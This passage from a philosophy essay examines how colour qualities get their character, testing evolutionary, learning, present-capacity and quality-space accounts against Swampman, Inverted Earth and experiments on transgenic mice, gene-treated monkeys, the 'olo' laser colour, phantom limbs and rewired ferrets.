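Another problem is that Swampman wouldn't notice the change. An ordinary learner gets better at something, but Swampman may sort colours exactly as well in the evening as it did in the morning. If it acquired the quality red at midday, nothing in how it sorts or describes tomatoes would have to change. Shea compares the build-up of content to the growth of friendship. Swampman at first has only imitation friendships, and real ones grow as it spends time with people. We can accept that a friendship has no exact beginning, and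 that two people may not notice when theirs began. It is much less plausible that someone could go from having no colour qualities to having all of them without any difference in what they could do or report.

### An infant's first colour

The learning account has a similar problem with ordinary people. Suppose an infant sees a red ball and has never seen anything red before. On the learning account, the infant's visual state doesn't have the quality red because it hasn't yet come to detect red through learning, and the same was once true of everyone who can now see red. Many people could accept this conclusion about Swampman, who doesn't exist, but not about every child.

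A defender might say that the infant's first sight of red has no colour quality. This isn't circular, because learning could begin with only a difference in how the brain responds to red and green, which becomes a difference in quality once the infant has used it. But if the infant could already turn its head towards the red ball and not the green one, it would be discriminating colours without colour qualities. That conflicts with how we introduced qualities, as whatever makes such discrimination possible.

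Shea avoids the problem for infants by counting evolution as well as learning. Colour vision helped the infant's ancestors, so the infant's first sight of red can represent red. This is sensible, but it no longer explains the quality by learning, and it still treats the infant differently from a chance duplicate that turns its head in the same way.

A defender of learning has a better answer for later colours. Shea notes that a single rule links the angle of a honeybee's dance to the direction of the nectar. A bee can therefore indicate a direction that no bee has danced before. If the brain's colour states also vary smoothly with hue, an infant who has learned about red and yellow things could see orange the first time it looks at an orange. This doesn't explain how the infant sees its first colour, because it has no rule yet to extend.

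### Functions without a past

Some philosophers keep the idea of function but drop the requirement that it depend on history. In the abstract of a talk, Rosa Cao gives two motives: historical theories fit badly with many people's intuitions about Swampman, and with the work of psychologists and neuroscientists, who freely posit representations.

Robert Cummins defines a part's function by what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood. On this definition, Swampman's visual states have functions from the moment it exists. They help explain how it sorts fruit, so relative to that capacity their function is to separate red from green.

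Shea objects that any capacity can play this part, which makes functions far too common. If an injury leaves a man unable to tell red from green, we can treat his tendency to confuse them as a capacity, and then his damaged cortex is performing its function. We can't conclude from Cummins's definition alone that something has gone wrong. Rosenthal doesn't need to, because he has already chosen the capacity that matters, which is telling stimuli apart. Mental qualities, on his account, are close to Cummins functions with that capacity specified. When the injured man can no longer tell red from green, Rosenthal says that the man has lost some mental qualities, not that they are malfunctioning.

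Bence Nanay suggests, as Shea explains, that an effect is a function if it would contribute to the organism's fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. Swampman's visual state then has the function of indicating red if responding to red in that way would help Swampman survive and reproduce. A note in *What really lives in the swamp* sets aside theories that use such forward-looking functions, because the Swampman case isn't meant as an objection to them.

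Shea's main worry about this approach is that almost anything would help in some circumstances. Colour vision does nothing for swamp people who live on grey fish, but it would help them if a berry bush grew nearby, so we have to decide whether that possibility is close enough to count. If we decide by asking which surroundings their kind evolved in, we are relying on history again, and the question has no answer for swamp people because they didn't evolve. Another problem is that a sterile Swampman has no relatives to help, so nothing it does will add to its fitness. We could say that colour vision would help if Swampman were fertile, but then the function depends on a body that Swampman doesn't have.

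Shea also objects that a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. This matters if we want functions to explain where an ability came from, but it matters less for mental qualities, since a theory of what red is need not explain how anyone came to see it.

Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini define a function as a stable contribution to a goal of an organism, such as survival or reproduction. An organism can have such a goal without thinking about it. Shea discusses an example from Paul Griffiths that shows why survival can't be the only goal. The males of several small Australian marsupials put so much effort into one mating season that many more of them die, yet their mating behaviour surely has a function.

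On this definition, Swampman's colour vision has a function if it helps Swampman to stay alive. Whether it has one in Swampman's first second depends on what "stable" means. If a contribution is stable when it would reliably continue, the colour vision has a function immediately. If the contribution must already have continued for a while, the colour vision has no function at first, and the account becomes slightly historical.

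Present goals can also supply some of the success and failure that Shea looks for in the past. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe two people, one of whom wears prisms that flip the image entering her eyes. Their visual systems carry the same amount of information about where things are, so correlation alone doesn't explain why we say the person wearing prisms misrepresents an object's position. Her goal of grasping the object helps explain this, because she reaches to the wrong side.

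Similarly, the swamp monkey that always reaches to the right of the grape will starve, and we can call that a failure before the monkey has a past. Shea could answer that a wish for the grape is itself a state with content, which a theory of content has to explain. But survival can be a goal even for a monkey that wishes for nothing. Survival doesn't pick out colours, though. A monkey survives by eating ripe fruit, so, as with the frog and its pools, its state might turn out to represent ripeness rather than colour.

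### Tye's optimal conditions

In Michael Tye's earlier formula, which doesn't mention functions, a state represents red if, under optimal conditions, it would occur when, and only when, something red was present, and would occur because the red thing was present. The causal condition rules out a state that merely happens to accompany red things.

The formula concerns what would happen, so Swampman seems to satisfy it as easily as Davidson does. But Swampman has no evolutionary past to make one set of conditions optimal.

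Pautz describes how odd lighting or colour-inverting lenses could make yellow things cause the brain state that blue things normally cause. The lenses are a cleaner example because the brain partly corrects for changes in lighting.

Suppose a blue surface sends the eye 80 units of short-wavelength light and 20 of long, and a yellow surface sends 20 and 80. The lenses swap these amounts. Let S be the state that Swampman's brain enters when its retinas receive 80 units of short-wavelength light and 20 of long. With bare eyes, Swampman is in S if and only if it is looking at a blue surface, and with the lenses on, if and only if it is looking at a yellow one. The surface causes S in both conditions. Tye's formula therefore implies that S represents blue if bare eyes are optimal and yellow if the lenses are.

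We can't justify the seemingly obvious choice of bare eyes by excluding lenses in general, because many people see best through glasses. Nor can we choose the conditions in which Swampman can tell the most surfaces apart, because the lenses only exchange the two amounts of light, and he can distinguish just as many surfaces with them as without them.

We could instead choose whatever conditions Swampman is actually in. Then putting the lenses on Swampman would change what S represents, so the lenses could never make Swampman wrong about a colour. Or we could choose the conditions in which Swampman would do well. Suppose it eats a berry whenever it is in S, and yellow berries are nourishing but blue ones are poisonous. Swampman would do better with the lenses, so S would represent yellow. If the yellow berries were the poisonous ones instead, S would represent blue. It is hard to believe that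 the colour Swampman sees depends on which berries are poisonous.

Tye later adopted a historical theory, in 2012 according to Pautz. It lets him choose between bare eyes and lenses as the normal condition for any creature that evolved, since its visual system has the function of tracking colours in one condition and not the other. But it also implies that Swampman has no colour experience at all, and Tye had already conceded in 2000 that it is deeply counterintuitive to say that physical duplicates could differ in their experiences. His change of view shows how hard it is to say what counts as normal without appealing to a creature's past. It doesn't show that Swampman's state has no quality, because the lens example leaves two candidates for what S represents rather than none.

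### Whether quality-space theory escapes the problem

Quality-space theory avoids part of the problem because an experimenter can test directly what Swampman can tell apart. She could map its colour discriminations with and without the lenses. Blue and yellow surfaces would swap positions, but both maps would have the same number of positions, related in the same way. She could therefore find out how many colour qualities Swampman has and how they are related without deciding which condition is optimal.

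The maps don't settle which quality S has. Rosenthal identifies a quality by the stimulus it lets someone distinguish from neighbouring stimuli, but S lets Swampman pick out blue surfaces with bare eyes and yellow ones with the lenses on. Berger's version has the same problem, because the lenses move yellow surfaces to the place on the colour map that blue ones had. His appeal to standard viewing conditions would settle which quality S has, but only if something made one condition standard for Swampman.

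A defender could say that the stimulus is the light that reaches the retina, not the surface. S then goes with 80 units of short-wavelength light and 20 of long in both conditions, and the ambiguity disappears. But the priming experiments by Norman and colleagues suggest that unconscious colour states follow surfaces more closely than light. If so, to identify their qualities we would have to include the light from everything around a patch as well as from the patch itself, and the stimulus for red would become a long list of different scenes.

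The remaining option is to identify S by its relations to Swampman's other colour states. Because colour space is asymmetrical, S has a unique place in it, and the lenses don't change that place. S then has the same quality with or without the lenses, and we don't need history or normal conditions to determine it. But the surfaces no longer help to determine the quality, so this is the structure-only account.

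## Inverted Earth: when the old role and the new role differ

When Swampman wore inverting lenses, nothing in its past could determine which of two colours its state represented. An ordinary person's past, by contrast, may point to one colour while her present state picks out another. *Inverted Earth* (Block 1990) describes the best-known case of this kind, which Block credits to the philosopher Gilbert Harman.

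### Block's traveller

Inverted Earth is a planet just like ours, except that each thing there has the complementary colour of its counterpart here. The sky is yellow, grass is red and fire hydrants are green. The inhabitants speak a language that sounds like English, but their colour words are switched too, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Scientists knock out a woman from Earth, fit her eyes with lenses that invert colours, repaint her skin and hair to match her new neighbours, and take her there. The lenses turn the light from the yellow sky into the kind of light a blue sky sends, so her brain enters the state it always entered under a blue sky. She notices no change, and when she says the sky is blue, everyone agrees.

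On Inverted Earth, snow is still white and coal is still black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* explain that Block did not swap black and white because shadows would stay dark and highlights bright even if black and white objects swapped colours. Lenses that reversed black and white would therefore make shadows look white to the traveller.

In older stories about inverted colours, the person changes while the world stays the same. Someone wakes up to find that tomatoes look green, learns to call that look "red", and eventually forgets that tomatoes ever looked different. Critics such as Dennett doubt that her colours are still inverted at the end, because nothing seems wrong to her any more and they may have switched back. Block's case avoids this objection because nothing inside the traveller changes in the first place.

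Block argued against the view that an experience gets its quality from what he calls its long-arm role, which begins and ends with things in the world, such as a tomato and the act of picking it up. A short-arm role stops at the skin. The traveller's states keep their short-arm roles but change their long-arm ones.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, Block thinks that her words and thoughts eventually change too. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Martin Davies. Suppose you can recognise Margaret Thatcher and you move to a planet where her double lives. The first time you see the double and think "That's Margaret Thatcher", you are mistaken. In time, such thoughts come to be about the double and so are correct. Likewise, a traveller who arrives at fifteen will mean yellow by "blue" fifty years later, and her visual states will correctly represent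 the sky as yellow. Block thinks the sky still looks to her as it did in her childhood. If so, the quality depends neither on the long-arm role nor on what the state represents.

If what an experience represents depends partly on things outside the person, and its quality consists in what it represents, then exact physical duplicates can differ in the qualities of their experiences. Block denies that quality consists in what an experience represents. Dretske, who derived qualities from evolved functions, accepts that duplicates can differ.

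### On arrival, after fifty years, and for children born there

Let S be the state that the traveller's brain enters under the blue sky of Earth and under the yellow sky of Inverted Earth. Her children complicate the case slightly, because babies don't inherit lenses. A child with bare eyes would simply see the yellow sky as yellow. So suppose that doctors there fit every newborn in her family with inverting lenses. Pautz describes a variant for the very long run, in which a species physically identical to ours evolved with such lenses in front of its eyes. This is the quality of S on each account:

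| Account | On arrival | After fifty years | Her child, with lenses | Species evolved with lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | Blue | Blue | Blue | Yellow |
| Learning | Blue | Yellow, if continued success counts as learning | Yellow, after some practice | Yellow, after some practice |
| Narrow present-capacity | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Wide present-capacity | Depends on the eyes we imagine | Depends on the eyes we imagine | Depends on the eyes we imagine | Depends on the eyes we imagine |
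| Structure-only | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |

On the evolutionary account, fifty years on Inverted Earth do not change what S represents, because natural selection shaped S to track blue long before the traveller was born. She sees the sky in the wrong colour until she dies, and so does her child, although both get about as well as anyone. One can therefore reply to Block that the meanings of her words change but her visual states still represent what they always did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that few philosophers have pursued this reply, but the evolutionary account supports it. After enough generations in which S helped lens-wearers find yellow fruit, S would have the function of tracking yellow.

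The learning account is harder to apply, because everything seems the same to the traveller and she makes no mistakes that she could correct. If only the learning that first shaped S counts, S keeps the quality blue for life. But Shea holds that feedback can explain why a habit persists as well as how it began. Whenever the traveller uses S to find the paint her neighbours call "blue", she succeeds by picking out something yellow. After fifty years, she has done this far more often than she picked out blue things on Earth.

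On the narrow present-capacity account, the journey makes no difference. S lets her pick out yellow things as soon as the lenses are in, so its quality changes then. One could object that the lenses only obstruct her real ability, as tinted glasses would. But most of us count the artificial lens as part of the eye after cataract surgery, and these lenses are just as permanent. We can't apply the wide account until we decide whether the eyes that could be attached include the lenses. Tye's older theory has a similar gap, since we must first decide whether optimal conditions include them.

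### A change that she can't notice

Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, asks whether wearing inverting lenses for a long time would change the colour contents of a person's visual experiences. He calls accounts on which the answer is yes "Yes views" and the others "No views". If qualities vary with contents, the learning account and the narrow account are both Yes views, and on both the traveller can't notice the change. On the evolutionary account nobody undergoes a change, but at some point in her family's history S would have a new quality in a child whose brain and lenses were just like her mother's.

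Block objects that the traveller can consult her memory. She remembers the sky on her last birthday, on the one before, and so on back to Earth, and she finds no point at which it began to look different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply, that her memories change along with her experiences. After fifty years, when she thinks "The sky looks as blue as it did when I was a girl", she means that it looked yellow then, and she is wrong. So memory can't show that her qualities stayed the same. But the reply only removes evidence against a change in her qualities, and gives no reason to think that one occurred.

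Another objection is that a quality shifting gradually from blue to yellow might be expected to pass through green, and it is hard to believe that the traveller would spend a decade under a green sky. Defenders answer that her thoughts about blue don't become thoughts about yellow by way of green either. But we can make sense of a word referring partly to one thing and partly to another for a while, and it is much harder to imagine a sky that looks partly blue and partly yellow in that sense. This objection affects the learning account but not the narrow one, on which the change is as sudden as the operation.

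None of this refutes a theory that allows for unconscious qualities. Rosenthal describes experiments on change blindness, in which people miss a change in a display and sometimes report that they still see the earlier item. Other tests show that their visual systems registered the new one. If awareness can lag behind perception like this, a change of quality that someone can't notice isn't absurd. But the experiments give only limited support for such a change in the traveller, because they show a brief lag for one item, while her lag would affect every hue and might last for years.

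The narrow account has one advantage over the learning account, because it ties the change in S to a change in the traveller's abilities that an experimenter could establish. Before the operation, S led her to pick a sapphire out of a tray of gems, and with the lenses in, S leads her to pick a yellow topaz. On the learning account, if S became yellow in her twenty-sixth year on the planet, she would gain no new ability that year.

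The narrow account implies that the woman on Inverted Earth undergoes a complete change of quality that she can't notice, but it has more trouble with someone who gets the lenses and stays at home. When she looks at the blue sky of Earth, her brain enters the state that lemons used to produce, and she says that the sky has turned yellow. Yet that state now lets her pick out blue things, so on the narrow account it has the quality blue, and her experience of the sky has the same quality as it did yesterday, even though it seems to her that the color has changed completely.

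If Rosenthal says that the woman at home is wrong about her own state, he has to explain why her awareness changed overnight when the quality she was aware of didn't. The obvious explanation is that when she looks at the sky, her visual system is now in the state it used to be in when she looked at lemons. If we don't call that a change of quality, we need another name for the difference that makes her cry out, and it is hard to see what qualities would still explain. This seems to me a much stronger objection to the narrow account than the traveller's failure to notice anything.

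### Place in the space or stimulus in the world

Rosenthal describes what makes a quality the one it is in two ways, so quality-space theory doesn't fit the narrow account as clearly as it seemed to. He says that each quality has a "unique location" in a space of qualities, and also that it enables a person to discriminate "a particular stimulus" from its nearest neighbours. The two descriptions pick out the same quality for ordinary people, but different qualities for the traveller and for Swampman in the lenses. If location determines the quality of S, it is still blue, but if the stimulus does, it changed to yellow as soon as the lenses were in.

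In *Quality-Space Functionalism about Color*, Berger says that a visual state represents red because its place in the space of visual states matches the place of red in the space of colours. This leaves open what S represents, because we can choose between two spaces of colours. In the space of an ordinary human being, the place that matches S belongs to blue, so the traveller misperceives the sky. In a space built from her own discriminations with the lenses in, yellow surfaces have that place, so she perceives the sky correctly. Someone who combined this second answer with the view that place alone determines quality would agree with Block that S represents something new but has its old quality.

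### Bright yellows and bright blues

Berger points out that people with normal colour vision can tell apart more shades of bright, saturated yellow than of bright, saturated blue. Suppose the traveller could distinguish twelve bright yellow samples on Earth but only seven bright blue ones (the numbers are invented). Her colour space then has twelve places on its yellow side and seven on its blue side.

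With the lenses in, the twelve yellow samples send her retinas the kinds of light that bright blue samples used to send. These twelve must share the seven places on the blue side, so she can no longer tell some of them apart. Bright blue samples now fall on the side with twelve places, and she can distinguish twelve of them if an experimenter prepares enough samples. Her space is as lopsided as before, but the lenses have switched which surfaces fall on each side, so she now distinguishes more bright blues than bright yellows, the reverse of the normal human pattern.

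This lopsidedness lets us say that S has kept its place, since S was on the side with seven places before the operation and still is. But it doesn't determine whether S should count as blue because of its side or as yellow because of the surfaces that now produce it.

The traveller would also disagree with the locals about how many shades of "blue" there are. If they have eyes like ours and no lenses, they can distinguish twelve shades of the colour they call "blue". A paint shop there might stock all twelve, but the traveller would see only seven. She might decide that the locals were better at telling blues apart, but she wouldn't conclude that her own experience had changed, because she could distinguish only seven blues on Earth too.

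She would notice something at sunset, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that green things tend to darken in reddish light, so the green peppers of Inverted Earth would look darker in it than red peppers do at home. Some simple arithmetic shows why the lenses don't prevent this. As in the Swampman example, a blue wall reflects 80 per cent of short-wavelength light and 20 per cent of long, its yellow counterpart does the reverse, and the lenses swap the two amounts:

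| Light falling on the wall (short, long) | Reaches her retinas on Earth, without lenses | Reaches her retinas on Inverted Earth, with lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Even daylight (100, 100) | 80, 20 | 80, 20 |
| Reddish sunset (50, 150) | 40, 30 | 120, 10 |

In daylight, the lenses exactly cancel the planet's color inversion. At sunset they don't, because the surfaces are inverted but the light isn't. The wall would look startlingly bright and blue. We can fix the story by giving Inverted Earth bluish sunsets, with 150 units of short-wavelength light and 50 of long. The yellow wall then reflects 30 units of short and 40 of long, which the lenses turn into 40 of short and 30 of long, the same as on Earth.

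Block answers such difficulties by saying that there could be people very like us whose physiology fitted the story. He needs some such assumption for the neighbours, who are supposed to talk about colours exactly as we do. But the traveller doesn't need a symmetrical colour space, because she can't notice a difference as long as her retinas receive the same light as before.

### Inversion between people and within one person

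Rosenthal argues that any inversion between two people's colour qualities would be detectable in principle. Our space of colour qualities is asymmetrical, so an inversion would change the relations among the qualities that stimuli produce, and experiments on what a person can tell apart could reveal the change. If your neighbour had your yellow qualities when she looked at blue things, for example, she would distinguish more bright blues than bright yellows. The difference might still be too small for anyone ever to find, so the argument doesn't show that we know our neighbours' colours match ours.

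Rosenthal adds that undetectable inversion would be impossible even in a symmetrical space. Qualities on opposite sides would have the same relations, so the space would represent them as identical, leaving no two qualities to exchange. This step is doubtful. A row of nine grey samples from black to white, each a JND from the next, is symmetrical about its middle, yet black and white are eight JNDs apart and anyone can distinguish them. By Rosenthal's own rule, stimuli that a person can discriminate produce different qualities, so black and white can't be the same quality. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker used black-and-white vision as an example of colour experience that could be inverted without detection. Rosenthal could reply that anyone who picks out white things thereby has the quality white, but he would then be identifying qualities by their stimuli and no longer by their places in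 the space. He doesn't need the argument about symmetrical spaces for human colour vision, because our colour space is asymmetrical.

Rosenthal's argument compares different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the separate idea of inversion within one person to Wittgenstein, who imagined someone saying that everything red looks blue to him today and everything blue looks red. Such a change would be detectable. Shoemaker argued that if a person's colours can differ from other people's for part of his life, they could differ for all of it, and that it might then be impossible for anyone to tell. Rosenthal can resist that conclusion because, even if the person got used to the change and forgot it, he would still distinguish too many shades of one colour and too few of another.

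The traveller's case is different, because the relations among her states never change. If those relations determine the qualities of her states, the qualities haven't inverted. If the stimulus determines them, they have, and an experimenter who brings samples from both planets can detect the inversion, but she can't. So Rosenthal's argument doesn't rule out a change in a person's qualities that she can't notice, and his definition of a quality by its stimulus implies that the traveller undergoes one.

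He could avoid this result by letting place alone determine quality. That would also give the right answer about the woman who stays at home, because the sky now produces a state with a different place, and she is right that it looks different. But he would then have to accept the holism he rejects, since a state's place in the whole space depends on more than its nearest neighbours.

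## Evidence from animals and people: new colours and rewired senses

Nobody can send a traveller to Inverted Earth, but biologists have separated animals' present abilities from their past in milder ways. They have given animals a cone pigment they had lacked, and connected eyes to a part of the brain that normally handles sound. An animal's behaviour shows what it can tell apart, but inferring a mental quality from that requires either a theory of qualities or a perceiver who can tell us what she experiences.

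### Mice with a human pigment

Mice, like most mammals, have only two kinds of cone, so they can distinguish only a fraction of the wavelengths that people can. Jacobs, Williams and colleagues (2007), in *Emergence of novel color vision in mice*, studied mice that carried the human gene for a pigment sensitive to long wavelengths. UC Santa Barbara's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* (2007) explains that a female can end up with three kinds of cone because the gene is on the X chromosome and each of her cells uses only one of her two X chromosomes. If one carries the mouse gene and the other the human gene, her retina becomes a random mixture of cones with the mouse pigment and cones with the human one, without anyone altering her brain.

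The mice faced three lit panels and got a drop of soymilk for choosing the odd one out. In the version Live Science describes, two panels were bluish-green and the third was orange. The experimenters varied the intensity of the lights, which made it hard for a mouse to succeed by brightness alone. The altered mice chose correctly in 80 per cent of trials and normal mice in a third, the rate expected from guessing.

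Our accounts of mental qualities differ on which qualities such a mouse has if it succeeds, though none of them predicts whether it will. On both present-capacity accounts, it has one quality for the orange panel and another for the bluish-green ones, because it can now tell them apart. On the evolutionary account, it's hard to see how it could have two, since no ancestor of the mouse left more descendants by making this distinction. Jeremy Nathans, one of the senior researchers, thinks the same event happened in these mice as in a distant ancestor of all primates. If he is right, they are about as close as a laboratory can get to the animal we imagined earlier, the first in its line to tell red from green.

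The result does refute the causal claim that a brain must evolve special circuits before it can use a third kind of cone. That claim would have helped defenders of the evolutionary account. If new discriminations always required natural selection first, evolved function and present ability would always match in real animals, and defenders could dismiss Swampman as a fantasy.

The defenders can reply that natural selection favoured the colour system as a whole. A general function of indicating colours seems too vague to give an animal two particular qualities, but a general function can sometimes produce specific ones. The immune system evolved to make antibodies against whatever germs turn up, and an antibody made against a germ that no ancestor ever met still seems to be for binding that germ. Perhaps the mouse's brain likewise evolved to compare signals from whatever kinds of cone it is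 connected to, and the new states are for telling orange from bluish-green.

This is a good reply, but it relies on more than evolution. The body makes a huge range of antibodies more or less at random, then multiplies the cells whose antibodies bind the germ, so the antibodies get their specific function from a kind of selection within one lifetime. The closest equivalent in the mouse is its training, which according to Live Science took about 10,000 trials. On the amended account, a mouse's new qualities would depend on its own learning as well as on its ancestors.

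It is also unclear whether the mice learned to see a difference between the panels during those trials, or saw it from the start and slowly learned that it led to soymilk.

### Colour-blind monkeys treated as adults

Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, largely avoided this uncertainty by teaching the monkeys the task before changing their eyes. The two adult squirrel monkeys had been red-green colour-blind since birth. A patch of coloured dots appeared in one of three positions among grey dots, and the monkey got juice for touching it. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkey could find the patch only by its colour. For each hue, the threshold was the saturation at which the monkey chose correctly 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 33 per cent.

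The monkeys took these tests for more than a year before treatment. They easily found blue and yellow patches, but even with this practice they never learned to tell a certain blue-green or red-violet from grey. The researchers then injected a virus carrying a human pigment gene into each retina. An estimated 15 to 36 per cent of the middle-wavelength cones began to make the new pigment as well as their own. About 20 weeks later, both monkeys began to find the blue-green and red-violet patches.

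The treated monkeys' new colour vision was weaker than normal. Their thresholds for these two hues averaged about 0.08 on the researchers' saturation scale, where the strongest colours tested were at 0.11. A female with three kinds of cone from birth had thresholds below 0.03. But the treated monkeys' improvement lasted throughout the more than two years that the team had followed them.

Mancuso and colleagues tested the neighbouring hues and found none that the monkeys confused with grey. If the altered cones had only become more sensitive to long wavelengths, the monkeys would have been as colour-blind as before, but would have confused a slightly different hue with grey. The monkeys could also pick out blue-green dots against red-violet ones. An earlier monkey that had received a faulty version of the virus showed no change in colour vision after a year, so the injection itself wasn't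 responsible.

The result surprised people because older experiments had shown that if an animal's eye receives no proper input early in life, the animal never sees well with it. Mancuso and colleagues note that doctors also can't restore vision to an adult who grew up with a cataract in one eye. Early experience is therefore a necessary cause of some visual abilities, but evidently not of this one. The improvement came at about the time the new pigment became plentiful, so the researchers conclude that the brain did not have to rewire itself. They suggest that it may have used circuits that already compared blue with yellow.

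On the present-capacity accounts, the monkeys gained new qualities when they gained the discrimination. A defender of the learning account has to say that the qualities came slightly later, once the monkeys had learned something from the new signals. But the pigment built up gradually. In another monkey, a fluorescent marker was faintly visible nine weeks after the injection and kept spreading until the twenty-fourth week. The brains of the two treated monkeys may therefore have received weak new signals for weeks before their scores improved, and after that the monkeys received juice for every success. So the experiment doesn't provide a case of discrimination without learning, though it shows that the learning can happen late in life.

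The evolutionary account can explain these monkeys more easily than the mice, because some female squirrel monkeys naturally have three kinds of cone and no mice do. Natural selection could have shaped the brains of all squirrel monkeys partly to handle signals from three kinds of cone. If so, a male would inherit states for telling red from green that he could never use without treatment.

Whichever account we prefer, we have to decide whether the monkeys gained new colour qualities or only a new way to earn juice rewards. Mancuso and colleagues write that the monkeys' inner experiences "cannot be determined". *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* adds that the better discrimination in the mice and monkeys needn't mean their visual systems represent colour along a new dimension.

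Suppose the old blue-yellow circuits now receive signals from two slightly different sets of cones, scattered at random across the retina. A blue-green patch might then produce faint specks of blue and yellow where the monkey used to see plain grey. The monkey could find the patch by its specks without seeing any new hue. Its ability to tell blue-green from red-violet counts somewhat against this explanation, since both would look speckled, but doesn't rule it out.

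Rosenthal would say that the monkey has new qualities in either case, because it can tell apart stimuli it used to confuse. On the structure-only account, the speckled patch involves only the old qualities of blue and yellow in a new arrangement. So two theories can predict exactly the same choices by the monkey but differ on whether it has any new mental qualities.

### A colour outside the normal range

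People can tell an experimenter more than monkeys can. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025, *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*) showed five people a colour that no ordinary light can produce. Any light that stimulates the middle-wavelength cones also stimulates at least one of the other two kinds, so under ordinary light the brain never receives a signal from the middle-wavelength cones alone.

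The researchers got round this by targeting single cells. They first mapped and classified between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each person's retina. A laser then aimed about 100,000 pulses of light per second at only the middle-wavelength cones, while an infrared camera system tracked the eye's tiny movements. The person saw a small coloured square, roughly as wide as a little finger at arm's length, slightly to the side of where she was looking. Fong and colleagues called its colour "olo".

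The participants made 222 colour matches, for olo and for other colours that the device produced, by adjusting a second light until it looked the same as the square. Even the purest blue-green light was not saturated enough to match olo, so everyone had to dilute olo with white. They called olo "teal", "green" or "green, a little blue" and always gave it the top saturation rating of 4, whereas pure lights of the same hue averaged 2.9. When the researchers secretly shifted the pulses by two cones, the square took on the ordinary colour of the laser.

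Three of the five participants were co-authors and knew the study's purpose, though they didn't know which trials used shifted pulses. The researchers also estimated that about two thirds of the light that cones absorbed went to neighbours of the intended cell, so the olo people saw was only part of the way to the colour that a perfectly aimed laser would produce.

Nothing outside the laboratory could have put these people's visual systems, or their ancestors', into this state. If each quality needed its own history of detecting something, olo would have no quality. But five people who learned their colour words in the normal way say it looks intensely blue-green. This is a serious problem for any historical theory that assigns functions to colour states one at a time.

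But historical theories needn't do that. If a speedometer's needle points to a speed that no car of its model has ever reached, it still represents that speed. Similarly, the colour system may have evolved to indicate colours by a general rule linking them to the balance among the responses of the three kinds of cone. If so, olo represents a blue-green more saturated than anything in the world. A learning account can use the same idea, much as it did to explain how an infant who knew red and yellow could see orange for the first time.

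The structure-only account needs no adjustment, because olo lies further out than teal in the space of colour states. Rosenthal can also accommodate olo. Participants can dilute it gradually until it matches an ordinary teal, so a chain of just noticeable differences connects the two. Olo is a small difficulty for Berger, because he maps a creature's colours by what it would discriminate under standard viewing conditions, which hardly include a laser aimed at single cones. He could allow unusual stimuli, but then his map must include qualities that nobody had before 2025, and perhaps many that nobody will ever have.

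Nobody in the experiment described a hue outside the familiar ones. Olo extends the colour space at one edge without adding a dimension, so we can't infer from it what the monkeys might have gained. Fong and colleagues propose a closer comparison, in which they would stimulate some of a colour-blind person's cones as if those cells contained the missing pigment, and then ask what she sees.

### When a brain area gets a new input

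In all these experiments, the new signals went to the usual part of the brain. Hurley and Noë (2003), in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, ask what happens when signals arrive in a part that used to serve something else. The activity there sometimes keeps the quality it had before, which they call dominance, and sometimes takes on the quality that normally goes with the new source, which they call deference.

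Their example of dominance is the phantom limb. The brain area that receives touch signals from the arm lies next to the one for the face. After someone loses an arm, signals from the face seem to spread into the arm's area. In many patients, a touch on the face then feels like a touch on both the face and the missing arm.

This counts against the narrow present-capacity account. The patient has no arm, so no state of hers now helps her to tell one touch on the arm from another. On the narrow account, the activity in the arm's area has the quality of a touch on the face if it helps her to detect such touches, and otherwise it has no quality. But she says that it feels like her arm. The imagined woman who dreamed of a tomato after losing her eyes raised the same problem, but patients with phantom limbs are real. A defender can still say that such a patient is mistaken about her own state,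 as Rosenthal's separation of qualities from awareness allows, but this is hard to accept because so many patients would have to be making the same mistake.

The other accounts fit the patient's report. The arm's area evolved to register touches on the arm, and the patient used it for that throughout her earlier life. Its states still have their old relations to one another, and they would register touches on an arm again if a surgeon could attach one.

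Hurley and Noë also mention people who were born without arms and nevertheless feel phantom ones. These people never used the area to detect touches on an arm, so the learning account can't explain the feeling in the way it explains an amputee's. They are unlikely to have learned it by watching other people's arms, since watching someone doesn't usually teach anyone a bodily sensation. The evolutionary account can explain the phantom, and so can the structure-only account, provided that the area develops its usual structure without an arm. Hurley and Noë did not know whether these people also feel a touch on the face in their phantom arms. If they do, the two kinds of case would be properly comparable.

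### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The best-known animal example of deference comes from ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains that if a surgeon damages one of the usual targets of the optic nerve in a newborn animal and cuts the fibres that carry sound signals, retinal fibres grow into the relay station for hearing. The auditory cortex then receives signals from the eye as it develops. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur's *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* reports that the rewired cortex contained groups of cells that each responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, and that these groups were arranged in a map, as in normal visual cortex.

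Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested how such a ferret would treat a light it detected with its auditory cortex. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes their design. They rewired only one side of the brain. Using the normal side, they trained the animals to go left for a light and right for a sound. Then they showed a light in the part of the visual field that only the rewired side received. The ferrets went left, but they should have gone right if activity in auditory cortex always had an auditory quality.

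The researchers also checked which part of the brain was responsible. According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, the ferrets still responded correctly after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, but lost the ability once the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed too.

The ferret's going left is weaker evidence of a visual quality than it may seem. The ferret had only two choices, so it would have gone left for anything that struck it as more like the training light than the training sound, even if the resemblance was slight. Hurley and Noë report that Block had a similar doubt and thought the cortex might have taken over the function of vision without its quality. *Against cortical reorganisation* goes further and questions how much of that function the cortex took over. Detecting a light doesn't require a map of angles, and auditory cortex may have applied its usual kind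 of processing to an unusual signal.

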